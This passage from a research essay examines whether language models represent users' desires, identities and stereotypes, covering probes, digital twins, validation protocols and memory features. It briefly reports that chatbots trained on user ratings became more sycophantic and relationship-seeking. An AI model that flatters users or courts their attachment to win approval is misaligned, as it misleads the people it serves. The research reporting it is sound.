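The best evidence that a model stores a representation of endorsement would be a probe that clearly beats the text classifier in new domains and tracks the user's attitude regardless of the model's own, along with patches that change the reply as predicted. The hypothesis would lose support if the probe worked only in its training domains, if it tracked the model's disapproval, or if both patches had the same effect.

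The researchers should also apply the probe after asking the model, "Would this user endorse this request on reflection?" If the probe worked only after that question, the model would probably be computing the answer on demand. If the probe failed even though the model answered correctly, the information might be at earlier words or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The researchers would have to patch the activations at those earlier words before concluding that the information was absent.

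Success would show that a model tracks something like Frankfurt's second-order volitions, which these users already have. Testing for a want that the user hasn't formed yet would take different conversations, more like the example of Fred and the diamond. In each one, Owen would say that his betting system makes money, paste in his bank statement and ask for a bet. The statement would show a profit in half of the conversations and a £2,000 loss in the rest. Owen's beliefs and request would be the same in both halves, so a probe that distinguished the two might be detecting what he would want if he read the statement properly. It might instead be detecting only the loss, so the set should also include users who say they bet for fun and don't mind losing.

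## How can a reading of a real person's desires be checked?

Leila asks a chatbot to help her plan a budget, and a probe on the model's activations indicates that she wants to save more for retirement. This reading can be wrong either because the probe misreads the model's representation of what Leila wants or because the representation itself is inaccurate.

A single score mixes the two. Suppose a probe matches the model's belief about whether users want to save 90% of the time, and the belief is true of 70% of users. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the reading is true of a user when both the probe and the model are right or both are wrong:

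0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

Most of the errors come from the model, not the probe, so even a perfect probe would score only 70%. A researcher who saw only the 66% might spend months improving the probe to gain at most four percentage points.

Most studies of user models check only whether the probe matches the model's belief about the user, or they use labels that the experimenter wrote, as Kwon did. Transluce's work on gender could test both whether the probe matched the model's belief and whether that belief was correct, because the participants had stated their gender in a survey. A person's desires are harder to record than their gender.

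### Five ways to measure a desire

The obvious check is to ask Leila, but people often don't act on what they say they want. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), the economists Beshears, Choi and colleagues describe a company where two-thirds of surveyed employees said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Some may have given the answer that made them look sensible. The economists still think self-reports should count for something, because it would be strange to work out what a person really wants without considering that person's own view.

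Leila's choices are a second source of evidence, but choices depend heavily on how someone presents the options. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, the figure was 86% to 96%, though probably not because so many more employees wanted to save. When an employer set no default and made everyone choose, participation was between these two levels, closer to that under automatic enrollment.

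Repeated choices are better evidence of what people want when people learn from their mistakes. New credit card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, they become a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The early fees didn't reflect a desire to pay them. But people can't learn this way from a decision they make only once, such as retirement, and they can repeat other choices for decades while wishing they didn't. In an American survey that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit.

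Researchers could also wait and ask Leila whether she is satisfied. Her answer will depend partly on luck, since she may regret locking her money away if her boiler breaks in March, and partly on how long they wait. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PRISM-X* that training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies made the chatbots more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in the short term, but the researchers worry about their long-term effects.

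The last measure is what Leila would endorse after learning about pensions and taking time to think. Beshears and colleagues give extra weight to choices that people make after training or education, but warn that some "education" is little more than marketing. A pension salesman, for example, might persuade Leila to want the plan that benefits him. Like Owen, she may also form the desire only by reflecting, in which case the probe was not wrong to miss it beforehand.

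### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement is noise, but part of it would remain even if every measure were perfectly precise. Beshears and colleagues give an example of someone who values anything that isn't immediate at half its full value. If saving costs Leila 4 units of enjoyment and brings her 6 units later, then a month in advance saving is worth

-(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1

so she plans to do it. On the day, the cost is immediate and counts in full:

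-4 + (½ × 6) = -1

so she spends the money. A survey in January and a bank statement in February would both be accurate and would disagree.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a company assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. It compares the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had contained salad.

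In their model, each user of an online platform has two parts. "System 2" looks ahead and has a limited appetite for videos. "System 1" is impulsive, and if a video is tempting enough, it goes straight on to the next one before system 2 can decide. Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Let each video be worth 2 to a user who still wants to watch, let the same time be worth 1 elsewhere, and let the user want five videos on average. Each further video then brings nothing and costs 1. If the probability that a video is tempting is p, the average number of unwanted videos is

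p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 - p)

| Videos on the platform | Average number watched | Net value to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None are tempting, and the user wants 5 | 5 | +5 |
| None are tempting, but they are varied enough that the user wants 10 | 10 | +10 |
| 80% are tempting, and the user wants 5 | 9 | +1 |
| 90% are tempting, and the user wants 5 | 14 | -4 |

A company that tracks only viewing would see similar success in the second and third rows. In the last row, a user who can foresee the result stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. A probe trained to predict how long people keep talking to a chatbot could go wrong in the same way, by learning what tempts people to continue.

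Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. Researchers who test a probe for desires must similarly decide which measure of desire to treat as correct, and they should do so before they see which measure the probe's results match.

### When people disagree with themselves

People don't always give the same answer twice, so no model can match every answer. If participants repeat 80% of their own answers after two weeks and a model matches 68% of them, its score relative to their consistency is

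0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85

By this standard, the model reaches 85% of what is attainable. For comparison, *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites evidence that even close relatives rarely exceed 68% accuracy when predicting what treatment a patient would want.

A model could score above the 80%, however. If each participant has a settled answer to every yes-or-no question but gives the other one 11% of the time, through carelessness or mood, their two answers to the same question will agree 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time. A model that had everyone's settled answers would match 89% of what they said, so 68% would be only 0.76 of the attainable accuracy. Dividing by people's consistency can therefore overstate how close a model comes to the attainable accuracy.

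Someone who gives a different answer about what they want may really have changed their mind. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since people can deceive themselves the same way every time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to replace research participants with language models, found that few of the studies it sampled considered noise or bias in the human answers they used as the standard.

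### Digital twins

The largest tests of whether models can predict individuals involve "digital twins", which are language models given information about a particular person and asked to answer questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and took it again two weeks later. In the paper's original 2024 version, twins based on these interviews predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers.

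In November 2026 the team published new results using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The participant's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

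The best twins reached 0.92 of the participants' consistency, but giving everyone the most common answer reached 0.75. Garg's formula for the share recovered, with the most common answer as the floor and the participants' consistency as the ceiling, gives

(72.8 - 59.3) / (79.5 - 59.3) = 0.67

So the twins captured a good deal about individuals, though less than 0.92 suggests. Simple decision trees did about as well, at 72.6%, but had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions.

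The participants also played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys helped to predict the participants' other answers, but not their choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time and 0.21 for the participants' own repeated choices. Desires inferred from conversation may therefore not predict what people do.

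Another group built its twins from a public dataset. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and more. The first twins averaged 72% accuracy on questions they hadn't seen, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the participants back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with the twins':

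| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here measures how close an answer is, so if a twin answers 6 and the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale, the twin scores 0.83. A model can score well by answering near the middle of the scale without any information about the participants, and random answers score 0.63. The correlation is more informative because it shows whether the twins' answers rank the participants correctly on each question. Using hundreds of earlier answers raised the correlation, but it stayed low.

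Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because of the questions they asked, as well as their newer model. In their interviews, participants had directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about unfamiliar subjects such as hiring algorithms.

People who talk to a chatbot about a budget reveal much less than they would in a two-hour interview. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a personality questionnaire as those people. Predictions based on the posts weren't consistently better than general expectations about how people answer, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did worst on people with very high or low scores,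 whom an average describes least well. But the study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

*PRISM-X* comes closer to testing desires. Kirk and colleagues trained a model on the ratings that people in the PRISM dataset had given to chatbots' replies, and the model learned a separate vector for each person. Two years later, 530 of those people compared this model with others without knowing which was which. They preferred it to a standard model and to one with a written description of them in its prompt. But it did only slightly better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. Either the vectors captured little about individual tastes, or those tastes had since changed or mattered less than shared ones.

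### From answers to activations

Even a twin that predicted Leila perfectly wouldn't show that the model represents what she wants, because the twin has her interview in its prompt and might just rephrase the sentence where she mentions her pension. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, makes a related objection to models that would predict the wishes of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. If a patient's messages contain evidence of their wishes, doctors and relatives can read the messages, and if not, the model can only go by what similar people want. Similarly, a probe for desires is useful only if it finds something that a careful reader of the conversation would miss or would need more effort to find.

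A few studies have compared activations with what people themselves reported or chose. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, used two sets of writing. In the first, 120 service workers wrote more than 10,000 short essays about how they felt and rated their own mood. In the second, 180 people wrote about news articles and were scored for empathy and distress. The researchers trained linear models to predict these ratings and scores from the activations of several small, older language models. One of the language models, HaRT, keeps a vector for each author and updates it as it processes more of their writing.

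The vector meant to represent the author was rarely the best predictor. In the original version of HaRT, people's average scores predicted from this vector had a mean correlation of 0.38 with their real scores, compared with 0.60 when the predictions used an average of the activations at every word. A researcher who looked only at the author vector would have missed much of the information, although the word activations probably benefited from that vector because HaRT uses it when processing each word. The scores measured feelings rather than desires, and people who are describing how they feel reveal a lot through their wording.

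*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether probes could identify, from a small model's activations, which of two chatbot replies a person had chosen. A linear probe was right 61.5% of the time and a small neural network 64.9%, compared with 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. The data pooled many people's choices, so the probes could learn only what people generally prefer.

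Kirin earlier reported 95.2% accuracy for a more complex reader of the activations but has since withdrawn the figure. In that test the chosen reply always came first, and the reader had learned to favour whichever reply came first. Its accuracy fell to 19% when the order was reversed, and was 64.7% when Kirin scored every pair in both orders.

The clearest failure comes from a film recommender. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, studied a language model that reads a written profile of a user's tastes and predicts how the user will rate a film. The model's activations for the profiles formed neat clusters that someone could easily have mislabelled "romance fans" or "crime fans", but the clusters reflected how the profiles were worded. The researchers compared them with the genres that 1,500 users had reviewed most and found an adjusted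 Rand index of 0.0008, where 1 means the two groupings are identical and about 0 means they agree only by chance. A linear probe for the user's favourite genre was right 45% of the time, while always guessing romance was right 53% of the time.

Steering also failed. Adding a vector to the activations raised the probe's probability that a user preferred crime films from 6% to 100%, but crime films moved by at most 0.2 places on average in a ranking of 330. The researchers then found that the model hardly personalised its recommendations, which explains these results. For each user, they had it rank one film the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed. When the model had full descriptions of the films, its ranking was no better than chance, and simply recommending popular films worked much better.

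Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the result to the model's training. The model had learned only from ratings of films that people had already chosen, so it could do well by estimating how generous each user was and how good each film was, without having to learn who would want which film. The result shows that tidy clusters and a responsive probe can't replace checking a reading against the users themselves, but it doesn't show that chatbots lack representations of what users want.

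### A validation protocol

No published study appears to have compared a probe's reading of what a chatbot user wants with that user's own record of it. A suitable study would recruit several hundred people who already plan to ask a chatbot for help with their money and consent to researchers analysing the model's activations. These conversations can be very personal, so the study would need to protect participants' privacy. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), software processed 20 participants' messages on their own laptops, and the researchers received only the results that participants had reviewed. A small open-weight model could also run on participants' laptops.

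A week before the conversation, participants would answer questions about what they want, such as whether they would rather save more or spend more now. The questions should be ones that people in similar circumstances answer differently. The researchers should mix them with questions on other subjects, so that participants don't arrive ready to repeat their answers to the chatbot. Participants would answer the same questions again a week after the conversation, to measure how consistent their answers are.

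The researchers would train the probe on some participants and test it on others. To find out whether it reports the model's belief, they would compare it with the model's revealed belief, as Transluce did. To find out whether the belief is true, they would use the participants' records. They would also compare the probe with four alternatives:

| Alternative | What it would mean if the probe did no better |
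| --- | --- |
| A text classifier, trained on the same conversations | The wording may explain the probe's success |
| The average for people with the same background and request | The reading may describe the group rather than the person |
| Asking the model what the user wants | There is no need to look inside the model |
| Asking the user one question | There is no need to guess |

Asking users what they want is a demanding comparison for a probe. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes about, for example, what they like to read, and then predict their decisions in new cases. Its questions often produced more useful information than the descriptions participants wrote themselves, with no more effort from the participants. The questions also raised considerations participants hadn't thought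 of, so asking people what they want may change it. Researchers should therefore take the probe's reading first.

The best test of whether the reading is about the individual would use pairs of similar people. The researchers would match participants by age, income and the wording of their requests, choosing pairs in which only one person wants to save more, and use the probe to identify that person. With 200 pairs, guessing would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a score of 65% would be good evidence. The researchers could also shuffle the records several hundred times, so that each reading is compared with a different person's answers. If the readings matched the shuffled records as well as the unshuffled ones, they would contain nothing about the individual. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) recommends a similar test for studies that use models as survey respondents.

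Three months later, the researchers would check what the participants had done with their money and ask whether they were satisfied. They would then give the participants clear information about their finances and a few days to think, and ask again what they wanted. If a probe matched the first record but not this last answer, it would be reading what people want when they ask for help, and nobody should use it as a guide to what they would want on reflection.

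## When do models represent a stereotype instead of the person?

If Leila asks a chatbot for help with a budget and says little else, the model can predict what she wants based on what people who send such messages usually want. This is often reasonable, and a librarian does much the same when recommending picture books to a visitor with a toddler.

How far a cue should change the prediction depends on how common the group is and how strongly the cue points to it. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's users is a teenager, so the odds are 1 to 9, and teenagers are three times as likely as other users to mention going to the mall. After a user mentions the mall, the odds are

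(1/9) × 3 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%. A model that adjusts its suggestions slightly on this basis is using the evidence well. A model that treats the user as a teenager will be wrong about three users in four. It will do even worse if its training text exaggerates how much teenagers talk about malls. The clearest error is to keep the inference after the user has said they are 45.

When a model has little evidence about a person, guessing the largest group is right more often than any other guess, but it is wrong about everyone in the smaller groups. In a study of real chats, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 guessed the largest group too often, whether that was men, people aged 18 to 34 or native English speakers.

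### When the user has said who they are

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether stereotypes can outweigh what users say about themselves. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. The user first introduces themselves, in some conversations stating their age, gender, race or income level. The user then asks for advice six times, each time mentioning a food, drink, hobby or character trait. Most of these items, such as miso soup for Asian people and beer for men, came from 141 social science articles. Some were real preferences of the group and others were only stereotypes, so some inferences from them would have a basis.

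The researchers trained linear probes on the introductions alone, with "no information" as the right answer when the user had stated nothing. They also gave the models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and indirect requests, such as one for a story about the user at a festival from their culture.

When users did not state their race, mentioning items associated with Asian people raised the share of conversations the probe classified as "Asian" from 7% to 99% in Gemma 2 9B and from 0% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B. The models almost never named a race when asked directly, but Llama's answers to the indirect questions mentioned an Asian identity 26% of the time, up from 2%. For example, one story about a festival featured Korean street food and K-pop.

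In other conversations, the user stated one identity and then mentioned items associated with another. Gemma's results include these:

| User's stated identity | Items associated with | Probe: stated / stereotyped identity | Indirect answers that mention: stated / stereotyped identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Man | Women | 56% / 41% | 46% / 9% |
| Non-binary person | Women | 37% / 60% | 31% / 26% |
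| Black person | Hispanic people | 24% / 74% | 46% / 2% |
| White person | Asian people | 32% / 68% | 34% / 2% |

Llama and the third model, OLMo 2 7B, preserved the stated identity better, except for gender. Llama's probe classified 39% of women with stereotypically male interests as men.

The results for gender are the most convincing, because the stereotyped gender also appeared in Gemma's answers. For race, when the probe's classification changed, the answers usually did not. The probe was trained on short introductions, so later in a conversation it may have responded to talk of Hispanic food rather than to a representation of the user as Hispanic. Another reason to doubt the probes is that Gemma's age probe classified every user as a child in conversations with no stated age and only neutral items, such as bread and water.

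Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding the probe's weights for the stated identity to ten of the model's later layers. For many combinations of identity and stereotype, the model gave the stated identity the highest probability in every conversation after this change. The correction worked less well for some groups, and succeeded only 53% to 55% of the time for non-binary users of Llama.

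Steering also overcorrected, making race prominent in the answers instead of returning them to what they would have been without the stereotypes. Before steering, OLMo mentioned being white in about 12% of its indirect answers to white users, whether their interests were neutral or stereotypically Hispanic. After steering, it did so in 91% of its answers to those with stereotypically Hispanic interests.

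This repair also requires the user to have stated an identity. When users had stated none, the researchers steered the models towards "no information", but this mostly failed. For example, Llama's mentions of a Hispanic identity after stereotypically Hispanic conversations rose from 34% to 42%.

### From cues to film recommendations

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared activations directly instead of training a probe for each group. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of conversations matched by topic, with and without cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang. Every conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations. They gave these conversations to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

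For each pair of conversations, the researchers calculated

signal = size of (activation with cues - activation without cues) / size of activation for the request alone

at the last token, averaged over ten layers that patching had identified as important. They measured the change in recommendations in two ways: how much the films' plot summaries differed, and how many more of the films GPT-4o labelled as associated with the group.

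Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models. For the Black-associated cues, recommendations changed more in conversations with a larger signal, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85. The highest correlation in the study was 0.87, for Asian-associated cues in Llama-3-8B, so the signal accounted for about 76% of the variation in how much recommendations changed between conversations. For adult-associated cues, most correlations were near zero.

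Cues associated with white people did not significantly change any model's recommendations. The models may already give everyone roughly the recommendations they would give a white user, which would fit Holmov and colleagues' finding that the default user is European. If so, comparing conversations with and without cues can't reveal an assumption that the user is white, because it affects both.

The signal doesn't show that a model has inferred anyone's race. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, a conversation about Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black families because of its topic. Their experiment with two kinds of cue in one conversation suggests that the particular topics matter a great deal. For example, they tried to reconstruct the activation difference for a conversation with both Black- and female-associated cues by combining the differences for each kind of cue alone. The reconstruction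 left about 35% of the difference unexplained when its parts came from versions of the same conversation, and about 90% when they came from a different conversation with cues for the same two groups. A general representation of "Black woman" should have transferred better between conversations.

In the three models tested, two kinds of cue together also changed the recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if race cues alone changed the plots by 0.20 and age cues alone by 0.10, both together would change them by about 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30. This may be partly because a list of five films has little room for both effects. Any change of wording can also alter the list slightly, and adding the separate effects counts this incidental change twice.

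### Removing the direction

Yan and colleagues next averaged the activation differences for each kind of cue to get a direction, v, and removed it from the activations, h, as the model wrote its list:

new h = h - α × (v · h) × v

When α is 1, this deletes whatever lies along v. When α is 5, it reverses that part and makes it four times as large, so the stronger settings do more than remove the cue's influence. The researchers compared this with a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics. The table gives the change in the share of films labelled as associated with the targeted kind of group, using the most effective α for each case:

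| Model | Target | Other cues present | Removing the direction | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Race | Age | -13.0 points | -4.9 points |
| Mistral-7B | Gender | Race | -16.9 points | +2.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Gender | Race | +1.4 points | -7.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | Age | Race | +1.8 points | -7.3 points |

Neither method was better for every model. Mistral's large reduction also required α = 5, and simply deleting the direction lowered the share by only 0.9 points. Removal usually changed the plot summaries more than the prompt did, up to 9.2 times as much in Qwen. But at high strengths, random changes of the same size also altered the plots.

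The method did not always separate one kind of cue from another. Removing Mistral's gender direction left race-associated films almost unchanged, but removing Qwen's race direction also cut age-associated films by 10.4 points. Some of what the method removes may also be useful, since a child who asks for films probably wants ones suitable for children.

### A different email without a stereotype

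Groups can receive different replies even if the model never represents the group. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "lovely" and "we". The other was more direct. For emails and job applications, the first style generally led to replies that were easier to read and used shorter words. GPT-4's replies to that style were also less formal.

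The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. Style still affected the replies, but the name made no significant difference. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the style 98.8% of the time and the name's gender 71.7% of the time. Because the replies came from GPT-4, this doesn't show that a single model detected the name's gender but didn't use it. The style probe may also have relied on little more than words like "maybe".

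Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender. The result for names counts against this, since a model that simplified its emails for women would probably respond to a woman's name too. A simpler explanation is that "Let's compose an email together" prompts a more conversational reply than "Compose an email". Women who write this way more often would still get less formal emails on average, but correcting the model's representation of their gender would not help.

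Conversation topics can have the same effect. In the real chats that Neplenbroek and colleagues studied, younger users more often discussed job hunting, one of the topics linked to lower recommended salaries. But topics explain only part of the differences between groups, since accounting for topic reduced the apparent influence of demographic traits by only about 14%.

### Speaking for a group

A model given only a group label may also make the group's members too alike. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with four models from 2023 that answered as members of those groups. The questions covered topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in the United States. The models' answers were less varied than people's for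 nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers to each question into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. When they raised the randomness of GPT-4's output, it became gibberish before its opinions were as varied as people's.

Some answers also resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than its members' own views. When asked about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues point out that text naming a group often comes from people outside it, and that members rarely label their own writing with the group's name.

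They attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text. This can't be the whole explanation. If 60% of a group supports a policy and 40% opposes it, the standard training loss is lower for a model that predicts 60% and 40% than for one that predicts 90% and 10%:

-(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67

-(0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1) = 0.98

Pre-training therefore penalises a model for exaggerating how common the majority's answers are. Post-training is a more likely cause of this exaggeration in chatbots, because it often rewards one kind of good answer. Wang and colleagues also suspect it in the GPT models. But a model fine-tuned on data without moralising replies also gave less varied answers than people do.

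### Right on average about what people want

Models can infer a person's priorities, as well as their traits, from group membership. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT a user's views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when the views were typical of Republican voters, and "democracy" and "global" more often when they were typical of Democratic voters. The study was small, and the researchers compared the answers mainly by reading them. Still, it illustrates how a model could misjudge someone who opposes abortion but cares more about the climate than the economy.

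Suppose 100 older and 100 younger people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. Seventy of the older people and 30 of the younger ones want a safe investment, and the rest want a risky one. A model given only their ages can predict "safe" for every older person and "risky" for every younger one, and it will be correct for 140 of the 200 people, or 70%.

Now take two of the older people, Margaret, who wants a safe investment, and Joan, who wants a risky one. The model makes the same prediction for both, so it can only guess which of them wants the safe one. A second model ignores age and uses what each person has written, which gives it the right answer 65% of the time for any individual:

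| What the model uses | Right about all 200 people | Right about which of two people of similar age wants the safe investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 70% | 50% |
| What each person wrote | 65% | 65% |

The first model scores higher overall but has no information about how Margaret differs from Joan. The second model's 65% in the last column is based on the assumptions that its errors about the two people are independent and that it guesses when it makes the same prediction for both.

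A model could use both kinds of evidence. If Margaret's messages suggest that she wants a safe investment, the probability that she does is

(0.7 × 0.65) / (0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35) = 0.81

If Joan's messages suggest that she wants a risky one, the probability that she wants a safe one is still

(0.7 × 0.35) / (0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65) = 0.56

These probabilities differ for the two women, but both are above 50%, so a chatbot that acts on the more likely option will recommend a safe investment to Joan as well. It could serve her better by treating the 56% as a reason to ask what she wants.

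## Does a model's representation of a user outlast the conversation?

On Monday, Nadia tells a chatbot that she wants to move to Lisbon. On Thursday, she opens a new chat and asks for help with her CV. If the model still represented her wish to move, it could suggest mentioning that she speaks Portuguese.

By default, nothing about Nadia carries over from Monday's chat to Thursday's. Talking to a model doesn't change its weights, and the model computed Monday's activations from Monday's text. During a chat, the software usually saves the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier words, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each reply. But Thursday's chat starts from different text, and the model can't attend to words outside it. Even within one very long chat, the model loses access to early messages if the software drops them to make room for new ones.

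Information about a person can still reach a new chat in four ways:

| Route | What persists | When it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Facts about the person in the model's weights | The person has written a lot in public, or others have written about them |
| Memory feature | Notes or old messages, which the software adds to the prompt | The software saved the right information and retrieves it |
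| Personal vector or adapter | Numbers fitted to the person's past messages, which the software adds to the model's activations or weights | Someone has built one for this person |
| Inference from new text | Nothing, because the model works out similar things again | The person's writing gives them away |

### Within one conversation

A user's belief can remain readable after the conversation changes subject. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025), a small independent project, used 121 claims that people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad. GPT-5-mini played users who thought a claim was true, thought it was false or weren't sure. The conversation then moved to other subjects for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question.

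A linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations at the end of that question identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time on claims it hadn't been trained on. A classifier based on the words alone scored 57.9%, and guessing would score 33%.

Kamdar then blocked the probed position from attending to the user's first message, which had revealed the belief, and retrained the probe. Its accuracy fell to 38–40%, while a probe for whether the claim was true stayed above 80%. The position could still attend to all the turns in between, so those turns apparently contained little information about the belief that a linear probe could read. The model seems to look up the belief when it becomes relevant, much as it does for characters in stories.

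Kamdar tested only one small model, with invented users, and could not reliably change its replies by steering. The directions separating "believes it" from "doesn't believe it" differed from claim to claim, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. Each direction came from only a few conversations, so noise may explain part of these differences.

Another small independent experiment tested whether Llama-3.2-3B's representation of the user changes when a different person starts typing. In each of the 48 unannounced switches, the first two messages came from a user in one age group and the next three from a user in another. In one conversation, a child asks about a teddy bear, and then an adult asks for a memo about project deadlines. The prediction of a probe for the user's age took between zero and two turns on average to switch to the new age group. When the first user announced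 the change, the prediction switched almost immediately.

One reader suspected that the probe relied on the topic and on the phrase "I think the age of this user is", which the experimenter had added to the end of the training conversations. A probe that recognised only topics would also switch from "child" to "adult" when the conversation moved from teddy bears to deadlines. When asked directly, the model said that most users were children, regardless of their actual age. A better test would have the child and the adult both ask about teddy bears.

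Other work suggests that models may not represent the user in a fixed place. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models use one set of directions for the person under discussion and another for the person discussed just before. These "slots" were not tied to a particular speaker, and the models did not treat information that users gave about themselves differently from other information.

What a direction represents can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points. The study examined properties such as factuality, not users' wants, but a researcher who trains a probe for wants on opening messages should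 still check that it works on later ones.

### Notes from earlier chats

Because the model has no memory of its own, memory features store information outside it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes the general design, in which a system keeps information about a user and selects or transforms part of it for each request. The system might add "wants to move to Lisbon" to the prompt when Nadia asks about her CV and leave it out when she asks for a soup recipe.

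The model then computes new activations from the note, just as it would if Nadia had typed it again. The sentence stored in the database is all that lasts from Monday to Thursday, and Nadia could read and correct it without interpretability tools. Researchers would need those tools only to find out how the model represents the note.

A note can also outweigh better evidence. In one informal test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had instructions to act as a helper for young children, but the user was plainly an adult discussing financial planning. The model acknowledged this in its written reasoning but decided to keep explaining things in a child's terms. In other conversations, it adapted to the user. An outdated note about Nadia could similarly lead a model to keep planning for Lisbon after her messages suggest she is staying.

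### A vector for each user

Instead of sentences, a system can store a steering vector for each user. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) builds one that makes the model write in the user's style, by comparing the user's past texts with versions in a neutral style:

user's vector = average of (activation for the user's text - activation for the neutral text)

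Other systems store preferences in a similar form. The system in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) keeps steering directions for five kinds of preference and adjusts them after each piece of feedback, so it doesn't need to store the full chat history. The directions take up much less storage than an adapter, which is a set of extra weights trained separately for each user.

These vectors last as long as someone keeps the file. Whether they represent the person is harder to establish, because a person's history also contains the subjects they write about. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested this with a system that compresses six of a user's past articles into eight vectors. A language model used the vectors to help it put a new article into one of 15 news categories. The researchers then replaced the user's history with others:

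| History given to the model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other people's articles, with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history beat a random user's by about ten points, but a patchwork of other people's articles on the same subjects did nearly as well as the user's own, so that gap alone doesn't show that the vectors had captured the person. For users who weren't in the training data, the user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, which was within the margin of error. News categories depend heavily on topic, so a personal vector might contribute more on a task that depends more on taste.

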